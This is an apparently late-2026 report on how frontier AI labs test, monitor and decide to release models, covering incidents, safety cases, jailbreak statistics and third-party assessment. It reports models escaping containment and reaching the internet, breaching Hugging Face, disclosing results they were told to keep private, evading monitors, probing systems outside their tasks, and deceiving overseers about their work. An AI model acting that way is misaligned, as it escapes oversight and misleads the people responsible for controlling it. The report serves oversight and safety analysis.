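In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones.

Despite these measures, a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September through a configuration mistake. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

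OpenAI had kept a few connections to outside services for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own AI agents, set to look for weaknesses in these services, found some in almost every one. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation" (Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Cyber tests may be among the evaluations that still need live access.

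OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each one. OpenAI has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further for frontier reinforcement learning and calls for structured safety documentation before any run continues.

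The review before staff use is probably the most important addition. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well the model behaves. Once staff start using the model, they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. If a capability assessment finishes just before public release, the model may have had this access for weeks before anyone knows what it could do with it.

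In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of the work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

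### Internal use at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's policy already accounts for internal use, because one of its thresholds depends partly on how heavily the company relies on a model. Anthropic also began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restrictions, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

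According to Infosecurity Magazine, the White House Accord, which Google and Anthropic signed, calls for internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems. A commitment to monitor models during training is weaker than a rule against staff using a model before it passes a review, because a company can monitor a model closely and still give it to thousands of employees the day training ends.

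AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge during development itself and that several established practices have not kept up. AISI wants to help developers agree on better, more uniform practices without imposing requirements.

### What earlier testing costs and what it catches

OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, though each covered only part of its work. OpenAI also reported that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses, so monitoring $100 million of computing would cost about $20 million more.

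A company that accepts these burdens alone may fall behind. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for one company acting alone. He expected research teams would have to move into the data centres, InfoCom reports. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem with stored copies of the web, which let models practise many online tasks without a live connection.

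The best evidence for the benefits comes from monitoring. OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This was an easy test, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it built the system. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the model had already reached the internet.

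OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to pause. If everyone keeps to these times, the whole response takes at most about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, but a model could publish stolen data in seconds.

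Monitoring at this scale also produces false alarms. When Anthropic widened its search for past incidents to about 481 million transcripts, a quick scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or roughly 2 per cent. A closer review by Claude found the four known cases and nothing else as serious. No company could have people read that many transcripts, so companies have to trust AI systems to decide which ones a person sees.

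More capability testing would not have prevented most of these incidents, because they happened during tests. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic were all running models without their usual cyber safeguards. Testing a model earlier and more often gives it more chances to do harm unless the test environment is secured first.

A company that has a secure environment and already plans a two-week bottleneck assessment before release can run it before staff start using the model instead. Employees get the new model up to two weeks later, but the release need not be delayed. If training continues after the assessment, the company may have to repeat some tests, which is easy with automated benchmarks but expensive with expert trials. For a model that may be the most capable yet, the wait is worthwhile because the company learns what the model can do before giving it access to its own systems.

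## How does an assessment decide whether a model is released?

Companies don't decide whether to release a model on test scores alone. When testers find a dangerous ability, or can't rule one out, the company's leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough for release. In 2026, companies usually released such models with safeguards. Anthropic withheld one model from the public, and OpenAI cancelled a release, though not because the model was too capable.

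### From a finding to a decision

Companies use different names for the steps, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Testers report what the model can do without safeguards.
2. The company rules on whether that ability reaches one of its thresholds, or whether it can't rule this out.
3. If so, the company chooses safeguards against the ways in which an attacker, or the model itself, could do harm.
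4. Testers attack the safeguards to find out how often they fail.
5. Senior staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. The company releases the model to everyone, limits who can use it or what it will do, or holds it back.

A model that is clearly below every threshold goes from step 2 to release. Frameworks differ on how to judge the remaining risk of other models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some list safeguards for each dangerous ability, while others require a second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place. Outsiders can check a list more easily, but a company could put every listed safeguard in place and still have a dangerous model if attackers have found a way around one of them. A second assessment could find that weakness, but it relies more on opinion.

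Safeguards can fail by letting harmful requests through or by blocking harmless ones. SecureBio measured both for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results. With safeguards on, Astra let through 17.1 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 1 per cent for Sol. Whether Astra is safe enough also depends on how much an attacker could learn from its answers to the harmful requests it lets through, and SecureBio has noted that such answers vary considerably in how risky they are.

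A company can also release a model gradually. Besides early access for trusted partners, the Forum mentions controlled experiments with users and limits on how many requests each user can make. Request limits don't help if an attacker needs only one good answer, and work best against attacks that need many attempts. At 100 requests a day, an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts to break into a system would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice.

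### Who decides

Most frontier developers separate the people who assess a model from the people who build it. The Forum also describes separating the assessors from whoever makes the final decision, so that the assessors can report bad news without weighing it against a launch date. The decision-maker should have the authority to stop a release or a training run, and formal responsibility for the remaining risk. If nobody has that responsibility, each team can assume that another team has checked.

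At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. For Astra, the advisory group worked from an internal report on the safeguards, parts of which OpenAI considers too useful to attackers to publish. In November 2026 OpenAI described the group's role more loosely, saying it "may" review determinations about whether the protections are sufficient.

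Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Its current policy also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when an argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision. Google's 2025 framework made internal safety and compliance councils responsible for approving the response when a model came close to a threshold.

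This separation protects the testers' findings from commercial pressure better than it protects the release decision. Testers may be free to report that a model is dangerous, but the people who receive the report also have to think about revenue and rivals. The Forum lists the standing to "balance competing organizational priorities" among the things a decision-maker needs. Someone in a company has to do that, and it is better that the testers don't. But outsiders would learn more about how those priorities were weighed if companies had to announce when leadership overruled its safety advisers.

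### Fixing the test plan in advance

Some developers write down their questions, tests, scoring rules and statistical methods before an assessment begins. This is called preregistration, and it stops a company from trying several analyses and reporting the one it likes best. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of looking safe in any one analysis. If the company can choose among five independent analyses, there is a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one makes the model look safe.

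The Forum acknowledges this benefit but thinks preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it. If OpenAI had been required to follow its original plan, for example, it would have had to rely on the protein test in which a variable name revealed part of the answer.

A company can still depart from a published plan, as long as it explains the change. The late change to a pass mark in the Boston laboratory trial did little harm, because the organisers made it before they knew who had used a model. OpenAI could have taken a similar precaution with its new tests of how much a model helps biology experts. It began replacing the old tests before it tested Astra. If it had also published the new thresholds before running the new tests, outsiders would know that Astra's scores hadn't influenced the thresholds.

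### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to produce evidence of safety, rather than look for evidence of danger as it does in an ordinary threshold ruling, so a gap in the evidence counts against going ahead.

A safety case for releasing a model with strong hacking abilities would start with the claim that the release won't cause severe harm, then divide it into parts that people can check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two dangers that its safeguards have to cover: a malicious person could use the model for an attack, or the model could attack something without anyone asking it to. To address malicious use, the company might argue that the model refuses most harmful requests, that filters catch most of the rest, and that account checks find people who keep trying, and it would need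 separate evidence for each claim.

The argument also needs evidence about how often the safeguards fail together. Suppose that refusals, filters and account checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, 0.1 per cent of requests get past all three (0.1³). If all three miss the same requests because the same trick defeats them, 10 per cent get through, which is 100 times as many. OpenAI trained Astra's refusals in biology separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. That is sensible, but measuring how often the safeguards fail together would provide stronger evidence.

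OpenAI announced on 18 November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, after publishing an outline of how they might work for training. It also began requiring stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training, and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. Commenting on the outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that safety cases would be enough but thought a full version would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

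InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce this. A company that writes its own safety case may overlook the same dangers there that it overlooked in the tests, so it matters who reviews the safety case.

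### Safeguards before proof

In 2025, companies began adding safeguards before they had proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stronger protections to keep it from helping people make weapons, because the company could no longer rule out through testing that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

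The practice then spread to cybersecurity. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Bloomberg Government. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

A precautionary ruling makes the capability tests less important and the safeguard tests more important. If the company assumes that the model is dangerous, it no longer matters much whether the model would beat virologists by 10 points or by 30. The company has to show that its safeguards work, and there is no agreed pass mark for that.

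### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to a few large technology companies through its Project Glasswing programme, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic wanted the partners to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

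What the model did to real software was the decisive evidence, more persuasive than any benchmark score could have been. But Anthropic chose its response largely by judgement. Its current policy has no cyber threshold that would require a restricted release, and it could have released the model with filters or waited to announce it.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber benchmarks and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

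The evidence of a leap was much stronger for exploiting flaws. On Epoch AI's cyber index, which combined about 15 benchmarks, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the comparisons that made the two look equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. AISI had also seen the later version complete a difficult simulated network attack, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

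It was harder to tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 major organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, software that people and AI tools had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

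Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. This conclusion supports Anthropic's decision to treat the model as unusual, especially since attackers would most want a better ability to exploit flaws. It is weaker evidence that a general release would have been disastrous, because no comparable model had been generally available.

The restriction gave defenders some extra time. In June, major organisations published around 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Project Glasswing claims to have found more than 10,000. But published flaws still have to be fixed, and attackers can read the announcements too.

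The extra time gained by restricting access was also limited. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in downloadable models had made the question of who should have access to Anthropic's model irrelevant. If the best downloadable models are six to seven months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI later estimated, a restriction can delay attackers by about half a year. Attackers can also get around the restriction itself. An unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's model within days of its launch, according to a headline in VKTR.

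### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Existing users of Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. It also planned a programme for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so users trusted with one dangerous ability would not get access to the others.

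The safeguards had improved, but the underlying model was no less dangerous, since Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. Filters screen for dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic set these filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then tends to unlock only those requests. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, and nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it based its decision to release on how difficult it had made them.

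The safety margin mostly affects innocent users. The safeguards reroute requests in less than 5 per cent of sessions. If they intervened in exactly 5 per cent, and 1 session in 10,000 were malicious, only 1 intervention in 500 would involve an attacker, even if the filters caught every malicious session. No test can determine whether this tradeoff is justified. It depends on how much harm the attacker could do and how much the other 499 users lose when a weaker model answers them.

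Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

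Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company still trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary coding more often. The dispute was partly about how serious a safeguard failure has to be before a company should withdraw a model, and there was no agreed answer. In November the Forum published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do and how easy they are to find and use, with comments open until 21 December (Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

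### GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI suspected that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It confirmed the suspicion on 1 September and released the model two days later.

OpenAI based its ruling mainly on tests in which Astra broke into a browser and an operating system without human guidance. It still had to use judgement, because its threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems and these tests covered only two. Irregular's tests had also suggested that Astra fell short of the threshold. OpenAI took the cautious option and treated the threshold as met, which committed it to stricter safeguards.

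The evidence on the safeguards was more mixed. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol only 59 per cent. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's attack programs had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Even with a 91.5 per cent refusal rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰).

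However, those figures are for the model alone, and an attacker would also have to get past the filters. Four private companies tried to break the whole system and received feedback on which safeguard had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, added protections against them, and continued testing.

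OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack something on its own. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to get into systems outside its task in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring, one layer of protection, had therefore weakened as the model became more capable, and OpenAI relied on Astra's better behaviour to make up for it. This was probably the largest judgement in the decision, since Astra may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

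The monitoring also had gaps. For some requests from other companies' software, the system could send an alert when a model exceeded its instructions but could not automatically stop the model.

A small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, followed by vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The table shows how often the model completed three kinds of security work with and without that access.

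| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Create a working demonstration of an exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| A broad set of advanced cyber requests | Not given | 3.5% |

For the first task, the type of account matters far more than the choice of model, since Sol's rate rises almost as steeply, from 5 to 90 per cent. Vetting users is therefore itself a safeguard. A criminal who takes over a defender's account would gain most of what the public filters block, and OpenAI plans for the theft of trusted accounts. Individual members must turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue.

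### Gemini 3 Pro and the same test at other companies

The release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was a simpler case, because Google concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. The evidence in Google's framework report included a score of 0 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks built by Irregular.

A score of zero is fairly good evidence that the model couldn't carry out such attacks alone. But Google's threshold concerns how much a model adds to the harm people can do, so the company also had to judge how much the model could help a hacker with parts of an attack.

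Several companies have reported results on this test, so we can compare their models' abilities with their release decisions, which is rarely possible. The scores for Google's and Anthropic's models come from Epoch AI, which confirmed with Irregular that results from different companies were comparable. The scores for Sol and Astra come from Astra's system card.

| Model | Average success rate | Decision |
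|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | General release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | General release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Release with cyber safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | Selected partners only |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Selected partners, and general release as Fable 5 with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | General release with safeguards, and more abilities for vetted users |

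Mythos Preview was the only model in the table that the public never got in any form, though its score was close to Sol's and half of Astra's. One test with about ten tasks can't capture everything that worried Anthropic, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of its rivals when it appeared. But the table fits the case histories. Above a certain level of capability, the release decision depended more on the safeguards available at the time, and on each company's view of them, than on how capable the model was.

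### Does commercial pressure shape the ruling?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of release decisions, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, and its own leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it wanted to make Fable 5 generally available "in a safe manner as soon as we could". OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on the same day it said a new round of attacks on them was still under way.

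The usual reply is that these companies built filters and monitoring before anyone had shown that a novice could make a weapon with their models. The filters annoy paying customers and the monitoring uses a good deal of computing power, so if the companies only cared about sales, they could have waited for proof.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a precautionary ruling can also be the fastest way to market. A company that assumes the worst can add its safeguards and launch, without waiting for proof that might require a laboratory trial like the one in Boston, which took more than a year. Commercial interest can therefore lead to the same decision as caution about a model's abilities, as long as the company also judges its own safeguards. A better test is whether, when the safeguards aren't ready, the company will hold back a model that it could sell.

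Assessments have changed or delayed several releases. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and spent part of the next nine weeks strengthening the safeguards for Fable 5. Amazon retrained a model after its trial found that the model gave too much help with radiological weapons. OpenAI delayed Astra and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted the head of the safety non-profit Fathom, who considered this a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

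According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Anthropic's delay is therefore not clear evidence that alarming test results slow companies down.

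OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, the only outright cancellation among these cases. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. These findings concerned alignment rather than dangerous capabilities. Altman described the cancellation as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads people about its work is both a poor product and a safety risk, so the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model that customers wanted. Mythos Preview is closer to that case, and Anthropic was selling a public version of that class within nine weeks.

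## Who checks a company's own assessment?

Companies usually choose who checks their assessments and what those checkers may see. Outside organisations tested several of the leading models of 2026 and sometimes disagreed with the developer, but they could not stop a release. The US government has a voluntary, mostly secret testing programme. Binding laws mainly require companies to publish their policies and report incidents, although Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

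### What an outside assessor can do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm the company's own work, test the model by other methods, or add expertise that the company lacks. The table shows what each kind of work requires and what it tends to miss.

| Function | Work | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
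| Confirmation | Repeat the company's tests | Nearly the same model version, with the exact prompts and scoring rules | Flaws in the design of the tests |
| Confirmation | Review the design of the tests | Test plans, scoring rules and statistical methods | Mistakes made while running the tests |
| Confirmation | Review the whole safety argument | Risk analysis, test evidence and the criteria for the decision | Differences between the documents and what the company does |
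| Other methods | Run the assessor's own tests | A representative version, perhaps also one with less safety training | Whatever the assessor lacks the skill to draw out |
| Other methods | Attack the safeguards | The model with its safeguards in place, and a list of known weaknesses | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |
| Added expertise | Design or run specialist tests | Depends on the task | Errors in the company's conclusions, which the specialists may never see |

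Suppose a company clears a model because the model fails a set of questions about laboratory procedures. To confirm the result, an outside biologist could check whether the questions cover the step where attackers get stuck and whether the pass mark is set correctly. The biologist can do this from documents, without using the model. The Forum thinks such reviews are most valuable early, while the company can still change the test.

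METR reviewed the whole argument about automated research in Anthropic's risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. A reviewer who checked only Anthropic's overall conclusion would have missed the second point. The Forum lists mistakes that such reviews often find, including circular arguments, selective use of data, and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

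A simpler check is to repeat the company's test. SecureBio's score for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test was between OpenAI's two scores, which is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly. Because both organizations used the same questions, the result doesn't show whether the test measures the right skill.

Repeating every test would take too long. If a company makes serious mistakes in 3 of its 50 evaluations, an assessor who repeats 10 at random has about an even chance of missing all three (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 ≈ 0.50). The Forum says assessors more often pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold than choose at random. This makes them more likely to catch a mistake that produced a strange result. But they may overlook a broken test that gives a score well below the threshold, which is the kind most likely to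 get a dangerous model released.

An assessor who uses different methods can catch what repeating the same tests would miss. For example, Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores where other tests showed a slight decline. AISI's simulated network attack also distinguished Claude Mythos Preview from its rivals, which several public benchmarks could barely do.

A failed attack on a model's safeguards is less conclusive than a successful one. Four private companies found no serious jailbreak of Astra's safeguards, but OpenAI's own staff then found new ones.

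Irregular mainly provided OpenAI with extra expertise, since it had built a hacking test that OpenAI did not have. Specialists in this role often help a company reach its conclusion without checking it, so a system card that names five outside organisations may not contain any independent checks. The Forum's definition is also loose in that it allows a company's own staff to do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams that assess the model and build its safeguards.

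### Access and time

The Forum leaves the timing and depth of outside work to the developer. METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, while its investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the July incident. The Forum also advises developers to provide only the minimum information necessary, and in practice they decide how much that is.

Assessors can set their own conditions. SecureBio doesn't let companies train on its tests and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. It may refuse a job if its tests wouldn't be adequately protected against misuse. When the results are safe to publish, it releases its own report or statement alongside the company's, and corrects it later if necessary.

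The right to publish is probably the most valuable of these conditions, because an assessor who can't publish depends on the company to report bad news. In a report on two pre-release versions, SecureBio concluded that help for experts planning something sophisticated remained "a critical biosecurity consideration". Readers can consult the report itself instead of relying on the developer's summary.

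Few organisations can do this work, and fewer can do it securely. An assessor may need a version of the model with weaker safeguards, and providing it creates another place the model could be stolen from. In August 2025 the Forum promised another publication linking its three functions to established terms for testing and accreditation. Its list of publications, which runs to the end of July 2026, doesn't include one.

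### What companies publish about their tests

Everyone without access has to rely on published reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts information about biology tests by who should see it:

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations |
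| 2 | Trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers and government agencies | Complete threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, techniques used to improve the model's performance |
| 3 | The developer and the few others who need it, such as security agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

The tiers exist because a detailed report could teach an attacker something or draw attention to a promising method. Details of a weakness may be shared more widely once the company has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

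The drawback is that the public can't see the parts of an assessment that most need checking, because threat models and elicitation methods belong mainly in the second tier. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was no consensus. As a compromise, the brief suggests that a company could publish how many hours it spent on elicitation.

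The brief also reports an argument that companies should disclose more when they claim a model lacks an ability than when they find that it has one. This makes sense because outsiders need the details to challenge a claim of safety, and those details are less useful to an attacker if the model really can't help.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. The checklist has 28 questions, some of them alternatives, in six groups:

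- **Threat relevance:** which threat the test concerns, what score would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, who or what grades them, and how well graders agree.
- **Elicitation:** which version the company tested, with which safeguards, and how it drew out the best performance.
- **Model performance:** average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
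- **Baseline:** how people did on the test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what would have proved it wrong, what it expects of future models, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and who disagreed.

OpenAI's report on Astra does well on several of these points. It gives the number of questions in each main biology test, the size of the expert groups, the scores that would have caused concern, and results with refusals counted in two ways.

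The last group is the most demanding, because a company could fill in the other five groups and still hide that it had two days to interpret the results, or that its biologists had objected. The last group also covers thezvi's question about what result for Mythos 5.2 would have changed Anthropic's mind.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, see the details that are too sensitive to publish and provide a statement for the report. This would give readers a second opinion on the material that the Forum's tiers withhold.

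STREAM measures how well a company describes a test, so a bad test with a full description would score well. Its authors include people who work at METR and SecureBio, which test models for AI companies and have an interest in how people judge such work.

According to McCaslin and colleagues, when STREAM appeared, model reports often left out basic details of method, and some companies changed public benchmarks without explaining how. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so their gaps do not show that the companies broke a commitment to follow it. The comparison was also meant to identify which STREAM recommendations are hard to follow.

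The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests at eight companies, three of them Chinese. It credits Anthropic with running its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but notes that the model wasn't tested for chemical risk, although Anthropic's threshold at the time covered chemical weapons. The comparison dates from November 2025, and newer models have since replaced all those it covers. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so it isn't neutral, but readers can check findings like these against the companies' reports.

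### What outsiders still can't verify

A reader of a system card can't tell whether the company ran other tests and left them out. STREAM doesn't solve this, because its questions cover only the tests a company reports. A published test plan would help, but only some developers write one.

It is also hard to check that the tested model is the one customers get. For example, only someone with access to both versions of Mythos 5.2 could measure how much the one METR tested differed from the released one. A company's report that it tried hard to draw out an ability (elicitation) is similarly hard to check, because outsiders can't repeat the attempt without a version that refuses less.

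Safeguards are even harder to check, because companies withhold some of the details to keep them from attackers. Even reviewers who see the internal documents learn only how the company designed the safeguards, which may work differently under attack.

The company itself holds much of the evidence about automated AI research. METR relied partly on what Anthropic told it about Mythos 5.2, and no outsider can independently measure how productive Anthropic's researchers are. This is awkward because Anthropic's promises of delay depend on whether it has crossed its AI research threshold.

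### Tests by the US government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

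The order binds federal agencies, but companies can decline to take part. These provisions cannot be used to require a licence or approval for new models. The benchmark also tests only cyber abilities, not the other two main risk domains, biology and automated research.

An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day review window. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each called Trump shortly before he was due to sign it. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies in their competition with Chinese ones. Industry executives had wanted about two weeks. OpenAI supported the original order.

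Thirty days is enough for most bottleneck assessments and for attacks on a simulated network, though not for a laboratory trial like the one in Boston. But the order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days would still comply.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework for these tests on time, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of what models could do in an attack. Officials briefed the companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which also noted that a company without an invitation would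 find it hard to decide whether to take part.

As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the test questions secret is useful because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rest of the framework. A secret threshold might stop a company from weakening a model just enough to stay below it, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

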